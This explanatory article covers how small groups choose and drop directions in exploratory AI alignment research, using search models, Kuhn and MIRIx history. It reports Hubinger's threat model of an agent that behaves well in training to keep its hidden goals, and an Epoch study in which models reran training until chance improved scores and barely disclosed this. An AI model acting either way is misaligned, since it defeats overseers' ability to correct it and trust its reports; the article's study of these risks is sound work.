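# How small groups organise exploratory AI alignment research when it is unclear what to study

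## The problem of doing alignment research before the questions are agreed

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone who puts a purpose into a machine should be sure it is the purpose they want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the phrase itself to about 2016, among researchers who feared that very advanced AI systems might one day take control from people. Other academics and engineers then adopted it for their own purposes, and it now covers anything from training a chatbot to follow instructions to proving theorems about idealised agents.

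Some of this work falls to groups of two to ten people who have a few months, little research experience and no assigned question. Their research is exploratory, meaning they are still looking for a question, whereas most researchers work on one that somebody has already set. They hope to produce a research agenda, which is a set of linked questions with a reason why answering them would help. To develop one, they run reading groups and research meetings, hold each other to writing quotas, change direction (sometimes often), find mentors, join programmes that let participants find their own questions, and occasionally publish their failures.

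### Why a group may not know what to study

Researchers disagree about what the alignment problem is. Jha and colleagues separate three ideals that are all called alignment. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so a model that invents facts is to that extent misaligned. Under "social judiciousness", a system fails if it creates or worsens a bad trend in society when people actually use it. A recommender that maximises clicks as its owner wished, but leaves its users addicted, meets the first ideal and fails the second. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems more capable than people, and what state of the world such a system would steer towards.

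These ideals can conflict. Suppose a group finds a way to make language models state fewer falsehoods. That should please somebody who worries about misinformation, but perhaps not somebody who worries about takeover, because the same change makes the model more competent, and a competent model with hidden aims is harder to oversee. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects, such as filtering the data that models learn from, serve several ideals at once. But a new group still can't choose its topic just by asking what "alignment" needs.

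People who agree on the ideal still disagree about how hard it is to reach. At a conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on takeover, debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. Each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject, and the other signalled how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions could not align superhuman systems, and Irving signalled high disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Others think the work is mostly done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article from early 2026, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

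There are also many research areas to choose from. *Expert Survey* reports how 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research, and a group of four might manage to try two of them. Published overviews are less useful for finding areas that such lists omit, since even Arb Research, which compiles a yearly review, admits that it mostly captures work clear enough to write a paper on.

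The systems of most concern may also not exist yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, describes the case that worries him most in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He argues that companies have good financial reasons to train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, and that those tasks reward gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, and such an agent has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals before its release. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Nearly two years later he still thought nobody had properly encountered the problem, because companies had done so little of the training that would cause it.

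Researchers can study stand-ins called model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a fault so that they know what a cure would look like. They have to judge how closely these models resemble a problem nobody has seen, and such judgements change. In the same two years, Hubinger cut his estimate of the chance of a different danger (that models turn out misaligned from their first stage of training alone) from 5–10% to 1–5%. A group that had chosen that question in 2024 would have seen it lose much of its importance while they worked on it.

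Success is hard to recognise, too. Hubinger points out that when a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether it misbehaved, researchers have a ground truth, so they can fix the fault and check again. They lose that check with a system smarter than its overseer, because the system may do things too complex for the overseer to follow. In November 2025 he judged that people could still understand what models were doing by direct review, though that judgement is likely to date quickly. Groups that work on concepts have this problem much sooner, however capable the models are. They often lack a good feedback loop, meaning a way to learn whether their work is going well in time to act on it. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a 2023 dialogue, Kwa looks back on a year in a group of about six at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for theoretical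 work on alignment. He says the project hadn't produced enough concrete problems to tackle, and so the group had "a severe lack of feedback loops".

### Deep uncertainty

Long-term planners call this predicament deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities to assign to the quantities in that model, and how to value the possible outcomes. They wrote for the research organisation RAND, with problems like sustainable development in mind. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses the same three-part definition.

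Risk is much easier to plan for when a group knows the odds and the cost. For example, a group that rents computers to train small models may know from its records that one run in twenty crashes. It can't predict whether a particular run will crash, but for forty runs it can budget for about two repeats. If the same group asks whether its method for catching deception in small models will also catch it in a system cleverer than its makers, it has no past cases to count. One member thinks deception leaves the same traces at every scale, while another thinks a cleverer system would learn to avoid leaving them, so they have no shared model for estimating a probability. And if the method also makes models more capable, they may not agree on whether they want it to succeed.

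The wider field is in much the same position. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The two men aren't estimating quite the same event, and nobody could have calculated either estimate by counting past cases.

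Lempert and colleagues recommend adaptable strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures, rather than the one strategy that is best for a single forecast. That seems sensible for a research group too. But their full method needs a computer model that can generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, and a list of measures for ranking them. A group that can't yet say what would count as a "goal" inside a neural network has nothing to put into such a model.

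### Kuhn's pre-paradigm period

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, an idea that comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is a concrete scientific achievement that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such achievement, and so no shared problems, methods or standards of success.

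Kuhn says that in such a field each writer feels obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. All facts look about equally relevant, so people collect them almost at random. Rival schools each emphasise the observations that suit their own theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, they spend much of their energy arguing with one another over fundamentals. Such a field can still progress, and Kuhn's best-known example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One school thought it was a fluid. That theory explained attraction and repulsion poorly, but it gave several of its followers the idea of bottling the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and this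 was his most effective argument in persuading other electrical researchers. His theory became the field's paradigm even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Alignment has rival schools, as Kuhn would expect of a field without a paradigm. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers mostly cite their own side. But some parts of the field look more settled than the whole. For example, model organisms are becoming a common method among people who study misbehaviour in language models. The field also has a peer-reviewed journal, the Alignment Journal, now open for submissions. Kuhn thought that specialist journals usually arrive with a first paradigm, but he limited the claim to the time before journals and other marks of a specialism "acquired a prestige of their own", so the journal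 is weak evidence either way.

Kwa objects to how people use the idea of a pre-paradigmatic field. After reading Kuhn, he concluded in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that paradigms are "kind of fake": they are approaches that caught on because they solved many people's problems, including those of people who had started with a different approach. He therefore advises researchers to work on the problems they think matter and, if they succeed, to try to solve other people's, without worrying much about whether the field is pre-paradigmatic.

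Kuhn's text supports much of this. He writes that paradigms gain their status by doing better than their competitors on a few problems that practitioners consider acute, and Franklin didn't win by negotiating a compromise between the schools. But the electricians could all see that the Leyden jar needed explaining, whatever they thought electricity was. If an alignment group removes deceptive behaviour from a small model, half the field may object that the model was too weak for the result to count. Kwa's advice works where people with different views would accept the same result as a solution. Elsewhere, somebody first has to turn a vague puzzle into a question precise enough to answer, which alignment researchers call deconfusion. Kwa's own group spent most of its year on that and did not finish.

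### Durable progress and churn

A paradigm is no use as a yardstick for three months' work by four people. A more modest test is whether the group left anything that later work uses. Durable progress, in this sense, shows itself in four signs:

- Other people use the result. They build on it, rely on it or correct it; a mention in a list of related work is not enough.
- A vague question has become testable. Jha and colleagues give an example: how often do methods that reduce false statements also strengthen the abilities a model would need for scheming? Nobody can even pose that question while "alignment" stands for both concerns at once.
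- A skill has carried over into what a member did next.
- Somebody recorded a dead end, with the reason. Early writers on electricity, Kuhn notes, almost never mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical to them. It turned out to matter. A note reading "tried this, didn't work" loses the same kind of detail.

Churn is the repeated starting and dropping of work that leaves none of the four behind. Dropping a direction is not churn in itself.

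Suppose three people have three months to study whether language models "really have goals". After five weeks of argument, they settle on a smaller question. They train a model to schedule meetings in a setting where filling the calendar always pleases the manager, then test which goal it pursues when filling the calendar no longer does. Of twenty copies trained this way, eleven fill the calendar and nine please the manager. When the group rewords the instructions, four fill the calendar and sixteen please the manager, so the test was measuring the wording. They give up in week ten and post two pages with the numbers and the reason they stopped. One of them later uses the method of separating two goals in a job testing commercial models, but after a year nobody outside the group has used the work.

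This group learned nothing about goals but still shows three of the four signs. The missing sign is outside use, which often comes late. Without the two-page post, another group might well train the same twenty models. If the three had instead spent two weeks on each of goals, values, agency and honesty, dropped each topic when it felt stuck, written nothing down and learned nothing they used again, their work would have been churn, however good the conversations were.

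A group can show all four signs while working on a question with no bearing on any dangerous system. Kwa thinks research is useless unless its line of attack is both tractable and relevant, and the four signs are much better evidence of tractability than of relevance.

### Three weaknesses in the evidence

Most of what anybody knows about how these practices work comes from the people who ran them or took part in them.

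Programmes select able people, some of whom may have found alignment jobs anyway, so counting the participants who get such jobs can overstate a programme's effect. For example, a programme might admit 30 of 600 applicants, and 20 of the 30 might have alignment jobs two years later. If 15 of those 20 would have found such jobs without the programme, its counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made to what participants did, is five people.

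Satisfied alumni are also more likely to answer surveys. If 40 of 100 alumni reply and 32 of those say the programme helped, the organisers can truthfully report 80%. If only 18 of the 60 who didn't reply would have said the same, the figure for all 100 is 50%. Publishing the response rate helps readers judge how large this bias could be, but it doesn't help with alumni who reply and are reluctant to say they wasted six months.

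Almost no programme has a comparison group. Organisers could draw lots among applicants they rate about equally, or follow up the people who narrowly missed a place. But a lottery means turning away someone they want, and rejected applicants have no obligation to answer questions. Even with a comparison group, one unusually productive member could change the result in a cohort of ten. Failure is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since a group that fails at a very hard problem might have failed under any arrangement. Kwa blamed his group's inexperience, its mentor's methods and poor communication between them. He also thought that a group of juniors without that mentor would have done worse, but he had no second group to compare with. Participants' accounts are better evidence of how and when a practice went wrong than of how much difference it made.

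## How to decide which direction to try and when to stop

A group that hasn't agreed on a question has to decide how many directions to try before committing to one, and when to give up on each. Participants' accounts are little help, because participants can't see how the same three months would have gone if they had chosen differently. Formal models give exact answers, but only if the group knows how likely each direction is to work, how long a trial takes and what success would be worth. A new alignment group knows almost none of this, but it can still use the models to see which of these unknowns would change its decision.

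### The order of steps in one project

Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, describes a habit that cost him more than a year. He would do the easy parts of a project first, then reach the hard part, meet a fundamental obstacle and have to throw out the whole plan, including the parts he had finished. (A stochastic decision process is a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance.)

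When every step of a project must succeed, his remedy is to start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. Suppose a group wants to test a detector for hidden goals in language models. In step A, it trains a small model that reliably pursues a hidden goal, which takes 1 week and works half the time. In step B, it builds the detector, which takes 4 weeks and works 80% of the time. If the group starts with A, it does B only if A works, so the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 weeks. If it starts with B, the expected time is 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 weeks. The chance that both steps work is 40% in either order, but a group that starts with A learns of a failure sooner on average.

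For a step that takes t weeks and succeeds with probability p, the score to rank by is (1 − p)/t, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. This assumes the group learns of a failure only at the end of a step. For steps that can fail at any moment, Steinhardt gives the score −ln(p)/t, and A still scores much higher (0.69 against 0.06). The two formulas sometimes disagree. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The first formula puts the easy task first, and the second puts the hard task narrowly first. But the order barely matters there, because under the first formula's assumption the better order saves six minutes out of about four hours.

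A long, fiddly calculation can wait if the group has done many like it, because it will probably succeed even if it is hard work. It is therefore wrong to shorten this advice to "do the hardest part first", as people sometimes do.

Steinhardt reports that after he changed his approach he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed, and this is one person's account with no comparison. The arithmetic doesn't depend on his experience, but it leaves out what he thinks produces the larger gain, which is learning about a step without completing it. He suggests looking at a few thousand examples before building a whole dataset, or putting a "cheating" version of a component into a prototype to see how well the project could possibly go. The group above, for example, might want its detector in order to retrain models that have hidden goals. It could first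 label the bad cases by hand and retrain on those labels. If retraining fails even with perfect labels, a real detector won't help, and the group has saved most of four weeks.

### Choosing between rival directions

Often a group has several directions and needs only one of them to work. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Economists now usually call it Pandora's box problem and describe it with closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, and a searcher must pay a fee to open it. In the version most relevant here, the searcher opens one box at a time and keeps only the best reward. For a research group, the boxes are directions and the fee is the time and money a trial takes.

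The solution gives each direction a number z, which Weitzman calls a reservation price. It solves the equation

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where X is the unknown value of the direction and E means the average over all the values it might have. To see what z means, imagine that the group already has a result worth z. A new direction helps only by the amount, if any, by which it beats that result. At z, the average improvement exactly pays for the trial. The group should try the direction with the highest z first, then the next highest, and stop when the best result in hand is worth at least as much as the highest z still untried.

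Suppose each trial takes 1 unit of effort, and results are valued in the same units. The first direction is a long shot, with a 20% chance of a result worth 10 and otherwise nothing. The second is safe, with a 90% chance of a result worth 4 and otherwise nothing. For each direction, let z be the value of a result already in hand at which the expected improvement from a trial equals the effort. Solving 0.2 × (10 − z) = 1 gives z = 5 for the long shot, and solving 0.9 × (4 − z) = 1 gives z = 2.89 for the safe direction. The long shot goes first because its z is higher, even though its expected value minus effort is only 1, compared with 2.6 for the safe direction.

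That looks wrong until one follows both orders through:

- With the long shot first, the group pays 1 and has a 20% chance of getting 10, in which case it stops. Otherwise it tries the safe direction, which is worth 2.6 after costs. The total is −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.08.
- With the safe direction first, the group usually gets 4. It should then try the long shot anyway, because a 20% chance of gaining another 6 is worth 1.2 and costs 1. If the safe direction fails, it should also try the long shot. The total is 2.88.

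Both orders yield each prize equally often. The difference of 0.2 comes from the fee saved when the long shot succeeds and the group doesn't have to try the safe direction. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives a more extreme example in which the searcher should open one box second even though it has a higher average value, a lower cost, a higher minimum and less variance than the other.

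The rule depends on assumptions that often fail in research. It treats the directions as independent, so a failure in one gives no information about the others. It also counts only the best prize, whereas a research group may get lasting value from a skill or a recorded dead end. In the original problem, the searcher also can't take a prize without opening the box. Laura Doval's *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (2017) drops this condition and shows that both the best order and the best time to stop can change. For example, a pilot study that the group could skip is worth running only if some possible result would change what the group does next. Suppose the trial in the example is such a pilot. If the long shot has failed, only the safe direction is left, and the group will go ahead with it whatever a pilot would show, so skipping the pilot raises the expected total from 3.08 to 3.88.

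There is some evidence that real laboratories gain from trying uncertain directions. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, includes simulations in which the same labs would have had substantially less output and fewer citations if they had not explored. But labs whose output can be counted and simulated are in a much better position than a group that has not yet agreed on what counts as output.

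### Dividing people between directions

A group of several people can try more than one direction at once. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should split its members between rival methods. He assumed that a method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, and that after some point each extra person adds less to that chance.

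Suppose four researchers choose between two directions. Direction A has a 55% chance of success if all four work on it and 52% if three do. Direction B has a 15% chance with one person. If three work on A and one works on B, the chance that at least one direction succeeds is 1 − 0.48 × 0.85, or about 59%. But if each person picks the more promising direction, all four will work on A, and the group will have only a 55% chance of success.

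Kitcher argued that ambition can help. If one member of a successful team gets the credit, and each member is equally likely to be that person, the fourth person on A has a 14% chance of credit but would have a 15% chance alone on B, so an ambitious researcher moves. This works between competing groups, but much less well inside a group whose members co-author everything. Such a group would have to assign somebody to B. It should first check how the chance of success on B depends on the number of people working on it, because a lone researcher's time would be wasted if nobody can make progress there without a partner to check their reasoning.

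Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, studied what happens when researchers see each other's results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated scientists repeatedly choose between an old method whose success rate they know and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Each always uses whichever method currently looks better, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. If everybody wrongly comes to believe that the new method is worse, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

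Bad luck can make a community abandon the better method. A method that works 55% of the time will give three or fewer successes in ten tries about one time in ten. If the whole community hears of that run at once, everyone may return to the old method for good, but if only two colleagues hear of it, the others keep testing. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities settled on the better method more often than fully connected ones, although they took longer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he found a similar benefit when scientists talk freely but start with stubborn beliefs. Combining stubbornness with poor communication gave worse results, because people stayed with bad methods for too long. His historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The theory was correct, but most researchers abandoned it after a large study in 1954 found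 no bacteria in stomach samples. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

Later work has weakened the result. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran the model with many other settings and found that less communication helps only when learning is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, each collects little data at a time, and the two methods are nearly equal. Otherwise, full communication is about as reliable, and faster. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) changed some of the model's assumptions, for example by letting scientists criticise one another and stay with a theory for a while after it starts to look worse. The effect of communication then varied greatly with the conditions.

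A small alignment group typically has little data and no clear favourite among its directions, so the narrower version of Zollman's result might still apply to it. But the simulated scientists in his model all interpret a success or failure the same way. The phage group, a circle of biologists in the 1940s, had to agree to study the same few viruses before they could compare results like that. These simulations are therefore weak grounds for telling four people in one room to talk less. It still seems reasonable to let one member continue with a direction for a fixed time after the others have lost faith in it.

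### When nobody knows the probabilities

In the search example, the long shot went first because the group put its chance of success at 20%. Suppose another member puts it at 10%. Then z falls from 5 to 0, and the trial is no longer worth running if the group has anything better to do. The safe direction goes first whenever the long shot's chance is below about 14%. A disagreement of ten percentage points can therefore determine whether the group tries the long shot first or skips it, and the group has no past cases to count that would settle the disagreement.

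Asking experts which direction to try only partly helps. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety research proposals and could talk through their disagreements. The study kept only the judgements they said they held with strong confidence. Even for the 92 pairs that remained, *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is presumably lower on a typical pair of proposals.

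Extending the search model to a searcher who learns about the odds along the way only partly solves the problem. Klaus Adam (1999) proved in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules. This could help a group that runs twenty similar experiments and gets better at predicting the next one. But the searcher still needs a rule for turning results into odds, and under deep uncertainty people can't agree on that rule because they can't agree on the right model.

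The ordering rule for steps is much less sensitive to errors in the probability estimates. In the detector project, step A should go first as long as its chance of success is below 95%. If its chance is 50%, it should go first even if step B is certain to fail. Two members could therefore disagree widely about both steps' chances and still agree on which to do first. Before a group debates a probability, it's worth checking whether any plausible value would change the plan.

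#### Small trials

Running a trial can replace some of the debate about which direction to try, but only if the group can interpret the result. Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026). In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest humans used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. A group that skips this step can easily spend a month on a difference that is only noise.

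Failed trials are harder to interpret. Steinhardt says that somebody whose broad approach fails has usually tested perhaps a thousandth of the ways to carry it out. If an approach has three steps that depend on one another, and ten ways of doing each, there are 1,000 combinations, so trying them one by one is hopeless. He looks for the reason behind a failure instead, because one good reason can rule out hundreds of combinations. He once spent months on different approaches before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason, although he'd had the data to see it within a couple of weeks.

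Two candidate directions for a first trial may both assume that small models misbehave in the same way as large ones. The search rule treats the directions as independent, with a separate trial for each. A group would do better to test the shared assumption first, because a clear failure would make both trials unnecessary.

#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a group drops a direction. In the search model, the searcher doesn't need one for a single box, because paying the fee reveals the prize. Research has no such clear moment, so a group can always believe that another week of work would produce a result. The group uses a stopping rule to settle how much work counts as a fair trial. For the detector, the rule might be to stop after three weeks if it doesn't beat a simple keyword search on new prompts by more than the run-to-run variation. For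 conceptual work, it might be to stop after four weeks unless two outsiders can restate the question and agree on what would count as an answer.

The evidence that writing down stopping conditions helps is only indirect. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced one AI model to think for longer between experiments, it commonly began to record numerical predictions and list conditions for ending an experiment early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with its computing time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain. The model also searched the literature much more widely, so it is unclear how much the stopping conditions contributed.

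A stopping rule can also end a good direction. A group may learn in week two that it was measuring the wrong thing, which makes a rule based on the old measure useless. Allowing one extension, if the group writes down its reason, seems a fair compromise. Every pivot from one research direction to another also has drawbacks.

#### Directions that are useful under several views

A group can also look for work that is worth doing whichever member is right. If two members disagree about whether deception leaves the same traces in models of every size, they can build a detector on a small model and test it on four larger ones. They predict different results, so the test is useful to both, and they don't have to agree on how likely each view is to be right. Lempert and colleagues recommend a similar approach to planners, on a larger scale.

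The drawback of this method is that, if every group used it, work that everybody finds fairly useful would attract far more people than it needs, while nobody would pursue a direction that would matter enormously if one unpopular view were right. Kitcher's argument gives the field a reason to want some groups to bet on that view, and the search rule also favours long shots. A group that holds an unusual view for good reasons should probably give it more weight than this method does.

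### What cheaper trials change

If a direction has probability q of being worth V and is otherwise worthless, the search equation simplifies to z = V − cost/q when the trial costs no more than its average reward, qV. (If it costs more, z = qV − cost, which is negative.) As the cost of a trial falls, z rises towards V, so the order depends more on how good each direction could be and less on how likely it is to work. The table adds a second long shot to the earlier example and cuts the cost from 1 to 0.1.

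| Direction | z when a trial costs 1 | z when a trial costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 10 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 5% chance of 10 | −0.5 | 8 |
| 90% chance of 4 | 2.89 | 3.89 |

The 5% direction isn't worth trying at the higher cost, but at the lower cost it goes before the safe one. A lower cost also makes unknown probabilities matter less. A direction that might be worth 10 needed about a 14% chance of success to go before the safe direction, but it needs less than 2% when a trial costs 0.1. Two members who can't agree whether the chance is 5% or 20% then don't need to settle the disagreement to decide which direction to try first.

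AI agents that write code and run experiments could lower costs in this way, and three pieces of evidence from late 2026 help show by how much. The first is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

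A trial of a research direction usually takes several such tasks. If it takes four, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent will finish the whole trial unaided less than 5% of the time. So for now somebody has to supervise the agents and step in when needed. Agents can also be expensive to run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day. A group of four on a short grant can't afford that, although it may not need to spend so much if its experiments are small.

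Jaffe and Sherburn measured something closer to a complete trial. They gave each person or model a fixed research problem and up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. The person or model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with a human expert, mostly for salary. If a group's trials resembled these tasks, using the model would cut its costs by a factor of about 30, which is more than the table assumes.

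Many alignment trials differ from these tasks, which came with a quick, reliable score that a group without a good feedback loop lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or slightly more, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also found no truly new component in any model's submission, but the human experts' submissions had none either.

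The third study tested directly whether models could invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all. People had to check every result. Two newer models, which had probably read about the human method in training, did better but still fell short of it.

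That checking should count towards the effort a trial takes. Suppose a trial originally took 1 unit of effort, with 0.6 spent running the experiment and 0.4 judging the result. Even if agents took over all of the running, the effort couldn't fall below 0.4, and a direction that might be worth 10 would need about a 6% chance of success to be tried before the safe one. Running more trials also produces more false successes. If a group tries ten worthless directions, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Repeating a promising result before building on it would catch most of these, provided a person decides in advance how many repeats to run and counts all of them.

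Agents help much less with choosing what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a ready-made problem, so they didn't test the ability to choose one. Baig and colleagues tested part of that ability and found that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences between safety proposals 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed 77% of the time. A group can easily run more of its proposals than it could a year ago, but letting a model that performs at this level draw up the shortlist would be unwise.

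## Reading groups and question-led research meetings

Four people who meet for three hours a week and don't yet have a research question could choose a paper, read it beforehand and work through it together. Or each of them could say what confuses them about alignment, and the group could try to resolve one of those confusions at a whiteboard, opening a paper only when they get stuck. Most groups do some of each. But three months of meetings come to less than 40 hours, so a group that spends most of that time on one activity will have little left for the other.

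### The *Alignment Research Field Guide*

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* (March 2019) makes the fullest argument for starting from questions. MIRI staff wrote it for MIRIx groups, volunteer groups in various cities whose basic expenses MIRI covered. MIRI described the advice as based on its experience of what makes research groups succeed or fail.

In the guide, MIRI mainly argues against thinking of research as "study, then contribute", where a beginner plans to learn what others have worked out and only then add something new. MIRI objects that there is always more to learn and that a beginner can't tell in advance how much is enough, so the second stage may never start. Meanwhile, the beginner comes to treat absorbing information as the goal rather than as a means of understanding something. MIRI suggests asking "What are my questions in this field?" and using those questions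 to decide when to go back to the papers.

MIRI also argues that this gives people a faster feedback loop. Someone who wants to add to the world's knowledge may wait years to find out whether they have, but they can often tell by the end of an afternoon whether they understand a problem better. The danger is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. MIRI guards against this by restating each claim until it is definitely true or false, which works better for mathematics than for a question like whether language models have goals.

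One possible meeting runs like this:

1. Everyone lists questions, confusions or half-formed ideas where the whole group can see them. If nobody has any, they should tell themselves that they must know how to solve the whole problem, and explain the solution until they get stuck.
2. People propose the topics that excite them most, and the group splits up around those topics.
3. The small groups talk for 45 minutes. They look for the simplest case that still confuses them and try to work through it.
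4. Everyone regroups for a few minutes to report what happened, takes a short break and adds new questions to the list. The cycle then repeats for as long as people want.

MIRI suggests that groups spend fewer than half of their meetings on existing material, and ideally fewer than a third. A group that meets twelve times would therefore have at most five reading meetings, and ideally no more than three.

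#### Transmitters and receivers

In the small conversations, MIRI recommends that two people do most of the talking in any five-minute stretch. One, the "transmitter", tries to convey an idea, and the other, the "receiver", tries to understand it. The receiver repeats the idea in different words, draws diagrams for the transmitter to correct, and looks for at least two things the transmitter might mean. Anyone else mostly watches for misunderstandings and says less than a tenth of the words, though people can swap roles.

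Suppose the transmitter says that a model which doesn't know it is being tested can't be deceptive. The receiver might ask whether that means the model would have no reason to deceive anyone, or that its behaviour shouldn't count as deception whatever it does. The first is a testable prediction about models, while the second is a proposal about how to use a word. A receiver who starts looking for counterexamples straight away may spend twenty minutes arguing against the wrong claim, so MIRI wants receivers to wait until the idea is clear before criticising it.

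#### Founders and members

MIRI tells founders to start by trying to do research with one or two other people a few times, because larger groups find it much harder to agree on a direction or even a schedule. The founders then invite three to six newcomers to a first large meeting, where the group elects a president who can set agendas and keep the group on track.

Known decision-makers choose the members, and attending a meeting isn't enough to become one. MIRI says the decision-makers should be free to turn people away without giving reasons. Newcomers start with small tasks, such as reading a paper or giving a ten-minute talk at their third meeting, and get larger ones as they stay.

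These rules may protect a small group from one disruptive person. They are also in tension with another of MIRI's aims, avoiding a hundred bright people who all ask the same questions from the same assumptions. Founders who choose members by instinct, without having to explain why, will tend to choose people who think like them. MIRI calls its models of group dynamics "half-baked" and tells readers to work out their own version.

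### What MIRIx groups produced

According to its page on MIRIx, MIRI wanted the programme to expose more people to AI safety problems and to help it find researchers to invite to its own workshops or hire. By the time of MIRI's review of 2014, there were 14 active groups, and around 85 people had attended at least one workshop. MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, according to its *2015 in review* (2016). If the number of groups stayed about the same, that is two or three sponsored events per group, though groups could also meet without MIRI's money. When MIRI (2019) announced the guide, it named three groups that were increasing their activity, one of which was just starting. MIRI ended the programme in 2024.

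Nobody appears to have counted the groups' research output. The 2015 review lists papers by topic and author but doesn't show which ones began in a MIRIx group. That leaves individual cases as evidence, and people are more likely to write up the ones that went well.

The Los Angeles group is the best documented. Its co-founder Scott Garrabrant describes its origins in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In late 2013 he had an idea about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that a long enough calculation would settle. An example is uncertainty about whether a program will print an odd number when there is no time to run it. Garrabrant described his idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local meetup. Demski correctly thought it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal of his own. The two started the first MIRIx group in April 2014 to work on Garrabrant's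 idea, and later abandoned the idea when they found that it behaved badly.

That August they visited MIRI to discuss the subject, and soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a much more precise problem, the Benford test. It uses a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. The first is 27, the second is about 7.6 trillion, and the third is too long for any computer to write out. Each number either begins with a 1 or doesn't, but for nearly all of them nobody can calculate which. Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many collections of numbers, suggests that about 30.1% of them begin with a 1 (more exactly, log₁₀ 2). An algorithm passes the test if the probabilities it assigns to "this number begins with a 1" converge to that figure as it moves along the sequence.

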